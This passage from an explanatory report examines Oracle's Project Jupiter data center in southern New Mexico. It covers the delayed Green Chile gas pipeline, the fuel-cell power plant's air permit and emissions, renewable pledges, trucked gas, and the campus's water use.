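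State Senator Jeff Steinborn tried to end the exemption with Senate Bill 39, the Microgrid Oversight Act, which would have applied the renewable standards to every microgrid above 20 megawatts. Project Jupiter would exceed that threshold more than a hundred times over. Cleanview's profile, which covers events to the end of April 2026, still describes the exemption as law and Steinborn's bill as a proposal.

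The exemption will run out well before Oracle's lease does. If the campus opens in 2028 and the legislature leaves the law alone, Oracle would operate for about seven years without a renewable requirement, then have about eleven years left on its lease with one. By the time the exemption ends, Oracle would have spent heavily on equipment that runs on gas and would have good reason to ask for the exemption to be extended.

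The developers have voluntarily pledged 500 megawatts of renewable energy by 2028 and another 500 by 2032. Together these would equal about 40 percent of the plant's 2.45-gigawatt capacity, but solar panels produce nothing at night, and in southern New Mexico they average perhaps 30 percent of their rated output over a year. At that rate, the first 500 megawatts would generate about 1.3 million megawatt-hours a year, or 9 percent of what the campus would use at a steady 1.6 gigawatts. The full pledge would supply about 19 percent, or perhaps 25 percent with wind turbines. Both are far below the 50 percent renewable share that the state requires of utilities in 2030.

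Oracle made a much more ambitious promise in its October announcement, to match all of the campus's energy use with carbon-free energy by 2031. Matching generally means buying clean electricity, or certificates for it, equal to the amount a company uses. That electricity can be generated elsewhere and at other hours, while the fuel cells at Santa Teresa keep using gas. To match 1.6 gigawatts with new solar alone, Oracle would need more than 5 gigawatts of panels, over five times the developers' pledge for 2032. Oracle didn't explain in the announcement where the energy would come from or whether it would match its use by the hour or by the year.

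The fuel cells could become cleaner. Robin notes that they can also run on hydrogen or biogas if those fuels become commercially viable. The cells also make carbon easier to capture, because the ceramic keeps the fuel apart from the air. Once the water is removed, the exhaust from the fuel side is about 95 percent carbon dioxide, whereas a turbine's exhaust is mostly nitrogen. American Electric Power, a large utility, has announced plans to use up to 700 megawatts of Bloom cells that support carbon capture. At Santa Teresa, however, the draft permit allows only natural gas as fuel, and the plant would release its carbon dioxide into the air.

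## Why is the gas supply late?

The pipeline that would bring gas to Project Jupiter has no federal approval and no permission to cross a short stretch of state land. Transwestern Pipeline Company, which wants to build it, had planned to start deliveries on August 15, 2026. The company lost its chance of quick approval that spring, after it failed to file a document about historic sites. The planned start date is now February 1, 2027, which also looks too early.

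### How much gas the campus needs

Transwestern, a subsidiary of the Dallas pipeline company Energy Transfer, would build the Green Chile Project, a buried 24-inch pipe running about 17.8 miles from an existing El Paso Natural Gas pipeline to the campus. The customer is Oracle's subsidiary Green Chile Ventures. The notice of the application in the Federal Register (2026) gives the cost as about $60.2 million, less than half a percent of the $15 billion the developers forecast for the power plant.

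The pipeline could carry 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day. A dekatherm is one million British thermal units, roughly the energy in 1,000 cubic feet of gas. According to *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026), that daily capacity is about 0.4 percent of the gas produced in the lower 48 states.

At full output, the fuel cells would need nearly all of it:

- Running at 2.45 gigawatts for 24 hours, the plant would generate 58.8 million kilowatt-hours.
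- The gas and electricity limits in the state's draft air permit work out to about 6,530 Btu of gas per kilowatt-hour.
- Multiplying the two gives 384,000 dekatherms a day, or 96 percent of the pipeline's capacity.

The close match is partly luck, because Transwestern applied in January 2026, when the developers still planned to use gas turbines, and kept the same capacity after Oracle switched to fuel cells. The 2.21 gigawatts of turbines would have needed about 330,000 dekatherms of gas a day if they also used their exhaust heat to make electricity, and more than 450,000 otherwise.

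Environmental groups argued after the switch that the need for the line had become uncertain, according to Construction Owners' *BLM Expedites Green Chile Pipeline Review* (2026). The plant's gas use at full output doesn't support that argument. Their case would be stronger if the state adopts the limit Oracle proposed in October, because the plant, at about 1.6 gigawatts, would then use 251,000 dekatherms a day and leave more than a third of the pipeline's capacity unused.

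### The state's refusals

To build the Green Chile pipeline, Transwestern needs a certificate from FERC, the federal regulator of interstate gas pipelines, and the right to cross each owner's land. Most of that land is federal. In May 2026, the Department of the Interior allowed the pipeline to cross 16 miles of it after a 14-day environmental review under emergency procedures, according to the announcement in Grant County Beat's *BLM issues rights of way for Green Chile natural gas pipeline*.

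The dispute with the state is over a 0.63-mile stretch of the pipeline's route across a parcel of state trust land. Stephanie Garcia Richard, New Mexico's elected land commissioner, manages this land, which earns money for public schools and other institutions. In March her office refused to let the pipeline cross the parcel, finding that approval was not in the trust's best interest, as New Project Media's *RISK* reported. Energy Transfer asked her to reconsider in April, and she refused again on July 15.

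The land commissioner, Garcia Richard, gave financial and environmental reasons for blocking the pipeline. It would bring the trust little revenue, according to *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again* (D’Ammassa, 2026). Garcia Richard wrote that it would benefit investors and developers but put an "extreme" burden on the state's water and natural resources. Stan quotes her as saying that approving it would mean "literally doubling down on dangerous emissions".

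The revenue argument fits her job most closely, since such a short strip of land can't earn much rent. The emissions argument concerns much more than the parcel, because if Transwestern moved the pipe onto neighboring land, the campus would burn the same gas and the trust would get nothing. Garcia Richard was also the Democratic nominee for lieutenant governor at the time, so she had a political reason to oppose an unpopular project, whatever she thought of its merits.

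Transwestern has at least three ways forward:

- It could go around the parcel on federal or private land. It would need permission from the new owners, and FERC would have to review the changed route.
- It could apply again in January, when a new land commissioner takes office.
- It could take the land through the courts. The Natural Gas Act lets a company with a FERC certificate do this if it pays compensation, and the US Supreme Court held in *PennEast Pipeline Co. v. New Jersey* (2021) that the power extends to land owned by a state.

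Energy Transfer said after the first refusal that the federal review would determine the final route. It may have been thinking of going to court. A FERC certificate could override the state's refusal. Without that certificate, Transwestern can't cross the parcel against the state's wishes or build on the 16 miles of federal land.

Energy Transfer is also planning a much larger pipeline from West Texas to Phoenix, with a branch called Red Chile that would run 50 feet from Green Chile, according to Nexithon Technologies. The larger pipeline wouldn't help the campus open on time. Its main line alone is about 520 miles long, and in April it had only entered the review that comes before an application, according to FERC's *Desert Southwest Expansion Project*.

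### How the quick federal approval failed

Transwestern first tried to avoid a full FERC case by using its blanket certificate, a standing authorization for smaller projects. Under that procedure, the company gives notice of what it wants to build and can go ahead without a separate FERC decision if nobody objects in time. Transwestern filed on January 29, 2026.

On April 13, FERC's staff objected to the request because Transwestern had not supplied a finding from New Mexico's historic preservation office that the line would affect no historic properties, which FERC's rules require. The company had until May 13 to file the finding. It did not do so by then or in the following two months, according to FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026), so the request became an ordinary application that needs its own review and decision.

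The Sierra Club's Rio Grande chapter, the Center for Biological Diversity and Food & Water Watch objected more broadly that blanket certificates are for minor projects and repairs (Food & Water Watch, *Environmental Orgs File Protest Against Green Chile Pipeline in Southern New Mexico*, 2026). The consumer group Public Citizen told FERC that the line's only use would be to supply nearly 3,000 megawatts of generation for one campus. FERC would have had to deal with these protests even if the historic preservation document had arrived, so the quick route might have failed anyway.

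In May, Oracle urged FERC to hurry, saying that "time is of the essence" and that its costs would rise substantially if the line missed August 15. But the line could no longer meet that date once the quick route had closed. FERC's staff planned to publish their environmental assessment on September 4 and then allow 30 days for comments.

The lack of a FERC certificate explains the missed date better than the lack of approval for the 0.63-mile crossing. Stan names the land commissioner, Garcia Richard, as the obstacle, but even if she had approved the crossing in March, Transwestern would still have had no certificate in August.

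### The attorney general's objection

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, challenged FERC's environmental assessment of the pipeline on October 5. He called it inadequate because it left out the effects of Project Jupiter, according to *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review* (Bowling, 2026). He compared this to studying a car's fuel line while ignoring "the emissions coming out of the tailpipe", and wrote that the campus and the pipeline have no use without each other.

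Torrez wants FERC to prepare a full environmental impact statement, which takes longer than an environmental assessment. The National Environmental Policy Act allows an assessment instead only if a project has no reasonably foreseeable significant effect on the environment. A power plant of this size plainly has a significant effect, so the dispute is over whether the plant's effects count as effects of the pipeline.

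A 2025 Supreme Court decision, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, makes that hard for Torrez to win. The court held that a federal agency reviewing a railway did not have to study the oil wells and refineries the railway would serve, and it told judges to defer to agencies on such questions. FERC doesn't regulate data centers, and it called the campus "non-jurisdictional" in its July notice. Torrez can argue that the railway would have served many separate businesses, while this pipeline has one customer whose plans are already known. That difference is real, but even if FERC had to study the campus's emissions, it could still approve the pipeline.

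### Why February 2027 looks too early

On August 14, Transwestern told FERC of the February 1 date. FERC's *Major Pipeline Projects Pending* (2026) still listed the pipeline on September 24, and news outlets had not reported a decision on it by early December. The December 3 deadline in FERC's schedule applies to other agencies that must issue federal approvals, not to FERC.

Transwestern originally allowed at most four months to build the line, since the quick approval could not have taken effect before mid-April and gas was due in mid-August. At that pace, it would have had to start building around October 1 to deliver gas on February 1, but the public could still comment on the environmental assessment in early October. If FERC approves the line in mid-December, the same pace would bring gas to the campus in mid-April 2027. A dispute over the state land could delay it further. More crews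 could speed up the work, because the line is short and crosses mostly open desert.

KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026) was therefore right to call early 2027 the earliest possible date. But an earlier pipeline would not have been enough to power the campus, because the fuel cells also need a state air permit to run. The plant's gas demand should also grow gradually. Nexithon reports that the permit application gives November 2029 as the completion date for the whole plant, almost a year after the campus is supposed to be fully open.

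### Could trucks replace the pipeline?

Oracle could start the first fuel cells with trucked gas but could not run the whole campus that way. Bloomberg's October report was about compressed natural gas, which trucks carry in high-pressure tanks. Gentin (2026), in *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*, also says Oracle is considering the idea and credits the nonprofit newsroom Searchlight New Mexico.

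Oracle has already supplied a site near Salt Lake City with gas by truck for more than a year, and it also takes truck deliveries at the campus it is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. These sites show that trucks can supply a data center, but not that they can supply one as large as Project Jupiter.

A large trailer of compressed gas holds roughly 400 dekatherms. At the fuel cells' expected efficiency, one load would supply about 2.5 megawatts for a day.

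| Power output | Gas needed per day | Truckloads per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2.45 gigawatts, the whole plant | 384,000 dekatherms | 960 |
| 1.6 gigawatts, the approximate output under the October proposal | 251,000 dekatherms | About 630 |
| 400 megawatts, a quarter of that output | 63,000 dekatherms | About 160 |
| 100 megawatts | 16,000 dekatherms | About 40 |

At full output, the plant would need a truckload of compressed gas every 90 seconds, day and night. Trailers vary in size, but even if each held 500 dekatherms, the plant would need nearly 770 a day. Tankers of liquefied gas carry about twice as much, so about half as many would be needed, but Oracle would need equipment to turn the liquid back into gas.

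Forty to 80 trucks a day seems manageable for a large industrial site and would bring enough gas to generate 100 to 200 megawatts. That is 4 to 8 percent of the plant's full capacity, or up to half of what one building needs if the four buildings share 1.6 gigawatts equally. It could be enough to test equipment and open part of the first building, which the companies plan for the first half of 2027. Powering a whole building would take a truck every nine minutes.

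The price of trucked gas is a smaller problem than the truck traffic. Trucked gas reportedly costs four times as much as pipeline gas. If pipeline gas costs $3 per dekatherm, trucking would add $9 per dekatherm, or about $140,000 a day for 100 megawatts. That is about 4 percent of the average daily value of OpenAI's contract for the same amount of capacity.

Delivering gas by truck would also leave little margin for interruptions. At 100 megawatts, a full trailer lasts about 37 minutes, so ten full trailers parked on site would cover roughly six hours of a road closure. The plan has no diesel generators to take over after that.

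### Would the federal permitting bill help?

Heatmap News used Project Jupiter as a test case for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a permitting bill that was before Congress in October 2026. The bill would probably make little difference to this pipeline. The Interior Department had already finished its review in 14 days, and FERC had published its environmental assessment. Transwestern lost the quick route over a document on historic sites, so a faster environmental review would not have saved that route unless Congress also relaxed the requirement for the document.

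New limits on what federal agencies must study could weaken Torrez's objection, particularly if the limits applied to pending cases. That would help Transwestern defend a certificate in court, but Project Jupiter would still need its state air permit.

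## How much would the power plant emit, and where does its air permit stand?

Under the state's July 2026 draft permit, Project Jupiter's fuel cells could emit 8.8 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. In October, Oracle proposed a lower limit that would allow about 5.7 million tons. Under either limit, the plant would emit far less of the pollution that harms people nearby than the gas turbines in the original plan. The New Mexico Environment Department (NMED) had until November 23 to decide on the permit, but as of early December there were no news reports of a decision.

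### What each plan would allow

The table gives the most that the power plant could emit in a year under each plan, in short tons of 2,000 pounds.

| Plan | Nitrogen oxides | Carbon monoxide | Fine particles | Greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines, applications of late 2025 | About 465 | About 490 | Under 500 | More than 14 million |
| Fuel cells, application opened for comment in June 2026 | 37 | 161 | 75 | 10.1 million, reduced to 8.8 million in the state's draft |
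| Fuel cells, Oracle's October 2026 proposal | About 24 | About 105 | About 49 | About 5.7 million |

The June row uses the limits in the New Mexico Environment Department's draft permit, except for the 10.1 million tons, which comes from the application. The turbine figures are less exact. The greenhouse gas total comes from the applications, as reported in KANW's *Data center Project Jupiter’s greenhouse gas emissions could rival NM’s largest cities* (2025). Oracle later told the state that fuel cells would cut nitrogen oxides by about 92 percent and carbon monoxide by 67 percent, according to Fierce Network's *Oracle does damage control after New Mexico data center backlash*. Working back from those percentages gives the turbine totals for those two gases. They are consistent with an Albuquerque Journal report that the two turbine plants together came close to 500 tons a year. The figure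 for fine particles is an upper bound, because each turbine plant had to stay under 250 tons of any one pollutant to avoid a stricter review.

The October row assumes the cut applies equally to every pollutant. Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%, Including Greenhouse Gases* puts the reduction in greenhouse gases at more than 3 million tons a year. Thirty-five percent of the 8.8 million tons in the state's draft is 3.1 million, so Oracle probably measured the cut from the draft rather than the higher figure in the application.

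The 35 percent reduction applies to the legal maximum, not to what the campus would emit. Most of the permitted emissions Oracle gave up would have come from reserve cells, so the plant was unlikely to produce them.

The lower limit would still stop the companies from using the spare cells to power a campus expansion without going back to the state. But NMED would have to write it into the permit, most simply by lowering the yearly gas cap from about 137 billion cubic feet to about 89 billion.

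### Why nitrogen oxides fall much further than carbon dioxide

Nitrogen oxides form mostly when a flame at roughly 1,500 degrees Celsius or more causes some of the nitrogen and oxygen in the air to combine. Fuel cells have no flame and run too cool for much of this to happen. The draft permit lists no pollution control equipment for them because they produce so little to remove, whereas the turbines would have needed advanced controls just to get down to 465 tons.

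The carbon in carbon dioxide comes from the gas itself, so those emissions fall only as much as gas use does. The fuel cells emit less per megawatt-hour than turbines running alone, which explains part of the drop from more than 14 million tons. The draft permit's figures work out to about 820 pounds of greenhouse gases per megawatt-hour, compared with roughly 1,000 to 1,140 pounds for a turbine running alone and about 730 for the most efficient gas plants.

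### Checking the 10.1 million tons

Readers can check the application's emissions estimate against the planned pipeline's capacity of 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day. Burning a dekatherm of gas produces about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide.

- 400,000 dekatherms at 117 pounds each gives 46.8 million pounds, or 23,400 tons, of carbon dioxide a day.
- Over 365 days, that comes to about 8.5 million tons a year.

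The application's figure of 10.1 million tons is 19 percent higher than that. The plant would need about 475,000 dekatherms of gas a day to emit that much carbon dioxide, which is more than the pipeline could deliver.

Most of the difference comes from a 15 percent safety factor that the applicant added to its calculation. The New Mexico Environment Department removed the safety factor in its draft explanation of the permit because the figure was already large. This lowered the figure by 1,323,145 tons to 8,820,970, within about 3 percent of the estimate from the pipeline. News reports from before the draft use 10.1 million tons and later ones mostly use 8.8 million, but the plant's design did not change.

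### Permitted and expected emissions

Permit applicants normally assume the worst case. Yucca Growth Infrastructure, the power plant company, assumed that every fuel cell, including the reserve, would run at full output all year.

In a March letter supporting the turbine permits, Oracle (2026) said actual emissions should be lower. It said emissions would rise in stages because the last building would open about 18 months after the first. It also expected the finished campus to use less power over a year than the application assumed, since the cooling equipment works hardest only on the hottest days.

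Both points apply to the fuel cells too. If the campus drew a steady 1.6 gigawatts, the plant would emit about 5.7 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, the same as the October limit. At an average of 80 percent of that load, the plant would emit about 4.6 million. Actual emissions may not fall much lower once all four buildings are open, because companies that have paid for AI chips want to keep them busy. The cells also need more gas as they age.

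The application's total was about twice what the city of Albuquerque emits in a year, according to *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D’Ammassa, 2026). By that comparison, the plant would still emit roughly as much as Albuquerque under the October limit.

### How the state decides, and whether greenhouse gases count

Yucca needs a construction permit under New Mexico's air quality rules to build the plant. NMED's Air Quality Bureau reviews the application and Yucca's computer model of how pollution would spread, then drafts a permit. If the public is interested enough, the department holds a hearing at which lawyers for each side present witnesses. The hearing officer makes a recommendation, and the department's secretary, or someone the secretary appoints, decides. State rules allow 90 days for a decision once the application is complete, plus a 90-day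 extension.

The department can refuse a permit if the plant would break an air quality rule or help push pollution above a state or federal standard. The legal test does not extend to whether the campus is good for New Mexico. These standards cover nitrogen dioxide, carbon monoxide, sulfur dioxide, particles and ozone, but not carbon dioxide.

The bureau's staff concluded in their July draft that Yucca's plant would not cause or contribute to a violation of any standard, and that the department could issue the permit on the basis of the modeling. They looked closely at ozone because the site is next to the Sunland Park area, which already exceeds the federal ozone standard. The plant's modeled contribution was 0.18 micrograms per cubic meter, less than a tenth of the level that regulators treat as significant.

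A plant of this type that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year must go through a stricter federal review, called prevention of significant deterioration, and use the best available pollution controls. The fuel cells would avoid this review because their highest figure is 161 tons, for carbon monoxide.

That also keeps greenhouse gases out of the decision. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) that greenhouse gases alone cannot trigger the stricter review. But if another pollutant triggers it, regulators can require the plant to limit its greenhouse gases as well. At Santa Teresa, regulators could have used such a review to make Yucca study carbon capture. The plant would emit millions of tons of carbon dioxide, but it avoids the review because it would emit too little carbon monoxide to trigger it.

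The New Mexico Environment Department (NMED) therefore lists greenhouse gases in the draft permit "for reporting purposes only". Its earlier public notice gave them only as more than 75,000 tons a year, which is less than 1 percent of the amount in the draft, so a resident who read just the notice could not have known the scale of the emissions.

The draft permit limits carbon dioxide indirectly, through enforceable yearly caps on gas and electricity. If Yucca exceeded the caps by enough to bring the plant under the stricter review, the state could treat the fuel cells as if they had never had a permit.

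### How the state would check the plant's emissions

NMED's staff accepted that fuel cells work but had doubts about the scale. The largest operating plant on their list of comparable projects produces about 25 megawatts, roughly 1 percent of the capacity planned for Santa Teresa. A 560-megawatt project in Texas had its permits but had not been built. The staff reserved the right to reassess what the equipment can do and warned that adding turbines or engines later could trigger the stricter review.

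The scale matters less for emissions than for reliability, because Yucca can test the equipment in small groups. The draft would require it to test about 1 percent of the groups that share an exhaust stack soon after they start up. Yucca would then test another 1 percent each year, starting with the least efficient untested groups. If the early results were good, it would have to test only two groups a year for each year's installations.

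After that, full testing would resume only if a result were ten times as high as the levels that had allowed the reduction in testing. If every unit emitted nitrogen oxides at that rate, the plant would produce more than 320 tons a year, against a limit of 37. As a safeguard, the draft requires Yucca to calculate the whole plant's emissions from the highest recent test result, so one high result could put the plant's calculated emissions over the annual limit. But with so few tests, Yucca might not find the units with high emissions.

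Leaks are harder to measure. The draft requires at least 98 percent of the gas entering the site to reach the fuel cells. A steady 2 percent leak would add about 1.5 million tons a year of carbon dioxide equivalent, because methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide. The 2 percent probably reflects the accuracy of the gas meters, not an expected leak, and Yucca would not want to waste gas it had paid for. But the meters alone could miss a leak large enough to matter for the climate.

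### The emails about doubled concentrations

Doubts about the modeling became public on October 15, when Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported that the estimated concentrations of some pollutants had doubled in recent modeling of the fuel cell plant, according to emails among NMED staff.

The concentration of pollution in the air people breathe can double even if the plant emits no more, because it also depends on the weather and on the height and location of the stacks. Moving the stacks closer to the fence, or correcting how the calculation treats wind flow around the equipment, could raise the estimated concentration considerably.

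A doubling matters more if the pollutant was already close to its limit. Twice the July estimate for ozone would still be less than a fifth of the significance level. Fine particles could be more of a problem, because dust and traffic around El Paso already use up part of what the standard allows. A doubled estimate weakens the July conclusion, which rested on modeling from April, but it doesn't prove that the plant would break a standard.

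Oracle and Yucca announced the 35 percent cut that same week, presenting it as a response to technical questions from the Air Quality Bureau and to public comments. If concentrations fell in step with emissions, a doubled estimate would still be about 30 percent higher than the original even after the cut. The companies would need to model the revised design to show whether it meets every standard.

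### From the first applications to a new plan

Acoma, the company that first applied for the project's air permits, submitted its turbine applications in late 2025 with large parts blacked out. The New Mexico Environmental Law Center asked the state to make the applications accessible, give notice in English and Spanish, and extend the 30-day comment period, according to *NM Environmental Law Center calls for greater access to Project Jupiter* (Buffalo's Fire, 2025).

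Opponents also objected that one power supply had been split into two applications. Colin Cox, a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, told the Albuquerque Journal that a single application would have triggered further review. The bureau considered the two plants separate. Cox's point was reasonable, because both plants would have served the same campus and their combined emissions were nearly twice the 250-ton threshold. The fuel cell plan made the dispute moot by putting all the generation in one application.

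In March 2026, Environment Secretary James Kenney granted a public hearing on the turbines after two state lawmakers asked for one. His department had received more than 7,000 comments, according to the nonprofit news network States Newsroom, and it moved its decision date from April 22 to July 21.

That hearing never took place, because the developers withdrew the turbine applications and Yucca applied for an air permit for the fuel cells on April 27. The state was still arranging the turbine hearing in March, so KUNR (2026) must be wrong to date the withdrawal to late 2025. The new application delayed the deadline for a decision by four months, to November 23.

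Public comment on the fuel cells opened in early June. By July 6 the state had received about 22,500 comments, but it also had reports that some were submitted in the names of people who didn't know about them, so the total is not a reliable count of opponents.

### The hearing officer and the Supreme Court

NMED agreed in July to hold a hearing on the new application, but the date was soon in dispute. At a scheduling conference on July 15, hearing officer Max Shepherd first seemed ready to start in mid-August, which would have left lawyers two days to prepare their initial filings, according to Bowling (2026), in *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit*. Shepherd then chose October 19, but in late July he moved the hearing to September 14, as Yucca had asked.

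The Environmental Law Center and the Center for Biological Diversity asked for Shepherd's removal on August 19, alleging that a series of rulings and reversals favored Yucca, Oracle and the department. Shepherd signed a recusal order three days later. Willis (2026) pointed out in *Project Jupiter hearing officer recuses after groups allege bias* that this was not a finding of bias. But the complaint was understandable, because the July reversal had come without a public explanation.

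On the night of August 23, the New Mexico Supreme Court halted the permit proceeding. New Energy Economy, a clean energy group in Santa Fe, had argued that a hearing was premature while the gas pipeline still lacked its own approvals, according to *Contested New Mexico hearing officer for Project Jupiter air quality permit hearing* (Bowling, 2026). The recusal and the stay came a day apart but had separate causes.

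Yucca asked the court to let the lawyers keep submitting written evidence during the stay, warning that the November deadline might otherwise be impossible to meet. The justices unanimously refused on September 1 without giving reasons, according to Bowling (2026) in *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request*. Yucca also wanted the state to appoint a new hearing officer in the meantime, Salas (2026) reported in *NM Supreme Court denies request from Project Jupiter developers*.

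On September 17 the court rejected two challenges to the project and let the permit process resume, KSFR reported. One was New Energy Economy's petition, and the other apparently concerned a well for the campus. The ruling allowed the state to consider the air permit before the pipeline had approval, but did not settle whether Yucca should get the permit.

The stay lasted 25 days, a much shorter delay than the developers had caused by changing their plan. But it came at a bad time for them because it canceled the September hearing and left the deadline unchanged.

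### The request for more time

By October, too little time remained for a full hearing and a decision by November 23. Neither NMED nor the new hearing officer would officially rule on the timetable, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026). On November 5, Gentin reported that the department and the developers had jointly asked to postpone the hearing.

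The October proposal probably required a delay. NMED had drafted its permit for a plant running at full output, and opponents could fairly ask for time to study a revised design and new modeling. A permit based on the old figures would also have been easier to challenge. Anyone who took part in the process can appeal the result to the state's Environmental Improvement Board and then to the courts.

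As of early December, no news outlet had reported a ruling on the joint request or a new hearing date. Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham, who announced the campus in 2025, leaves office at the end of December 2026. A decision after that would fall to the next governor's administration, which may be less committed to the project.

### The arguments over the permit

Oracle mainly argues that the plant meets the law. It told reporters in July that the application met "all air quality requirements" and that state staff had thoroughly checked it. The draft permit largely supported this, and the department has little room to refuse a plant that passes the legal test. Opponents can answer that the draft came before the emails and the October redesign, and that the department has never dealt with a fuel cell plant anywhere near this size.

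The site is now desert, and the plant would add 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Oracle also stresses that this is 92 percent less than the turbines would have emitted, though the state never approved the turbines and nobody built them. The difference is large, and it matters to people in Sunland Park and El Paso, where ozone is already a problem.

In its March letter, Oracle set a goal of paying for projects that would permanently cut nitrogen oxides by at least 100 tons in New Mexico or the surrounding air basin. Oracle made that pledge for the turbines. If it kept the pledge for the fuel cells, the cuts would be nearly three times the plant's permitted 37 tons, but the draft permit doesn't require this.

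Climate is the opponents' strongest argument, but it is also the issue on which the permit process gives them the least power. In July an energy expert told state lawmakers that the plant would emit more than all of New Mexico's existing power plants combined and return the state's electricity emissions to 2005 levels, States Newsroom reported. That estimate predates the October proposal, which would cut the plant's emissions considerably but still leave them substantial.

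Oracle has responded with a promise to match all of the campus's energy use with carbon-free energy by 2031. *Oracle's renewable energy plan raises questions over Project Jupiter emissions, local benefits* (Willis, 2026) noted that the clean power might not directly supply the campus. The promise is also voluntary, so the state could not enforce it through the air permit.

Each side accuses the other of abusing the hearing schedule. Maslyn Locke, a lawyer at the Environmental Law Center, argued that a rushed hearing would deny opponents due process because they had thousands of pages to review and expert witnesses to prepare. Oracle accused the opponents of "deliberately foot-dragging" after having months to prepare. The opponents had the better case over the summer, when the hearing date moved forward by five weeks on short notice. Oracle's complaint weakened in November, when the developers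 themselves asked for a delay.

Locke also warned that the plant would be practically impossible to undo once built. *Project Jupiter in New Mexico* (Ceballos, 2026), an article for the environmental group Earthworks, similarly describes the plant as a potential polluter "for decades to come". The draft permit has no expiration date, although the department could cancel it under certain conditions. Oracle will have regular chances to change technology as worn-out modules are replaced, but the permit wouldn't require a change.

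## How much water would the campus use?

The finished campus could run on about 22 acre-feet of water a year, as the developers promised, if the fuel cells need as little water as Oracle claims. Construction takes much more. A farm well that supplies the site pumped about 316 acre-feet between April and August 2026. The county's contracts don't appear to limit the campus's total water use, because the cap that commissioners approved ended up covering only potable (drinkable) water.

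An acre-foot, the unit of water rights in the western United States, is about 326,000 gallons. Bowling (2026), in *US Rep. Stansbury voices concerns about New Mexico water use*, equates it with a year's supply for two or three homes. The public argument has mixed several uses of very different sizes:

| Use | Amount | Acre-feet a year |
|---|---|---|
| Offices, kitchens and restrooms | 20,000 gallons a day on average | 22 |
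| First filling of the cooling loops | Roughly 2.7 to 4.5 million gallons (estimate) | 8 to 14, once |
| Gas turbines, since dropped | Nearly 1 million gallons a day | About 1,100 |
| Fuel cells | Negligible, according to Oracle | Close to zero |
| Construction, with some for a sod farm | More than 103 million gallons from April to August 2026 | 800 to 1,000 at that pace |

Some higher figures are probably legal maximums rather than forecasts. Food & Water Watch's *Project Jupiter Data Center Unmasks Big Tech's Playbook* (2026) warns of up to 2.2 million gallons a day, or about 2,460 acre-feet a year. That is close to the 2,400 acre-feet that the well's owner is legally allowed to pump each year for all its customers.

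### Closed-loop and evaporative cooling

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. An evaporative system removes the heat by letting some water evaporate into the outside air, so it needs a constant supply of new water. Each gallon that evaporates carries away a little over 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. One gigawatt of computers produces 24 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day, so cooling them entirely by evaporation would take about 9.4 million gallons a day, or 10,500 acre-feet a year. Operators also have to flush out some water to keep salt from building up.

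In a closed loop, water circulates through sealed pipes, picking up heat from the chips and releasing it to the air through outdoor equipment. Pitcock wrote in January that Oracle's tanks "only need to be filled once". That is nearly right, but technicians have to replace water lost to leaks and repairs. Maldonado told legislators that some water also has to be replaced because of corrosion. Even if Oracle replaced all the water every five years, the replacement water would average under 3 acre-feet a year, based on the estimate in the table.

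A closed loop uses more electricity than evaporative cooling. On a hot afternoon, refrigeration equipment that releases heat to dry air typically uses one unit of electricity to move three or four units of heat. With evaporation, one unit might move six. For a gigawatt of computers, that means 250 to 330 megawatts for cooling instead of about 170. The difference shrinks in cool weather, when fans can do much of the cooling. At Santa Teresa the extra electricity would come from gas, so Oracle's choice saves water but somewhat increases emissions.

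Food & Water Watch is therefore right that closed loops need more energy. Its claim that they need more toxic chemicals is weaker. The water in a loop contains additives against corrosion and bacteria, but it stays in the pipes unless someone drains them or they leak. Operators of evaporative systems also treat their water and regularly discharge some of it.

Meta's Los Lunas campus, a smaller data center in New Mexico, uses an average of 213.4 acre-feet of water a year, mainly for cooling, according to *Data Centers and Water Use* (Chakeres, 2026). That is about 190,000 gallons a day, two and a half times the 75,000 gallons in Maldonado's slides. Project Jupiter would use about a tenth as much as Los Lunas if its total stayed within 20,000 gallons a day.

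### Offices and the first fill

Pitcock compared the four finished buildings' daily water use to that of a typical office, with most of the water going to kitchens, restrooms and breakrooms. The developers' figure of 20,000 gallons a day fits that description, since it would be about 13 gallons for each of 1,500 workers. The county's agreement also allows a peak of 60,000 gallons a day, or 67 acre-feet a year if the campus used that much every day.

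Oracle said in February 2026 that the first fill of the cooling loop would be non-potable water from existing commercial rights, but it didn't give the volume. Engineers often allow 6 to 10 gallons in the loop for each ton of cooling capacity, a unit equal to about 3.5 kilowatts of heat. For 1.6 gigawatts, that is 2.7 to 4.5 million gallons. The real volume depends on the length of the pipes and the size of the tanks, but even several times that much would be a small one-time use compared with the water used for construction.

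### What the word "potable" changed

After the September 2025 vote, negotiators moved the water cap from the draft leases to a memorandum and then to the community benefits agreement, where it applies only to potable water.

Christopher Schaljo-Hernandez, who approved the final contracts for the county, said commissioners had understood the 20,000 gallons to cover all operations. In April 2026 the developers' website still described 20,000 gallons as the average daily use of "the full data center campus buildout", according to Haussamen (2026) in *Project Jupiter water use claim rankles opponents and supporters*. Elsewhere the site promised to limit water use to employees' domestic needs.

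Because the contract caps only "potable" water, the limit covers water from the local utility but not from the sod farm's irrigation wells. These wells count as non-potable largely because they weren't built to drinking-water standards. As a reader explained in a comment on Haussamen's article, they don't need the 40-foot surface seal required for potable wells, but they can draw from the same aquifer. A gallon from an irrigation well can therefore lower the water table as much as a gallon from the utility without counting toward the limit.

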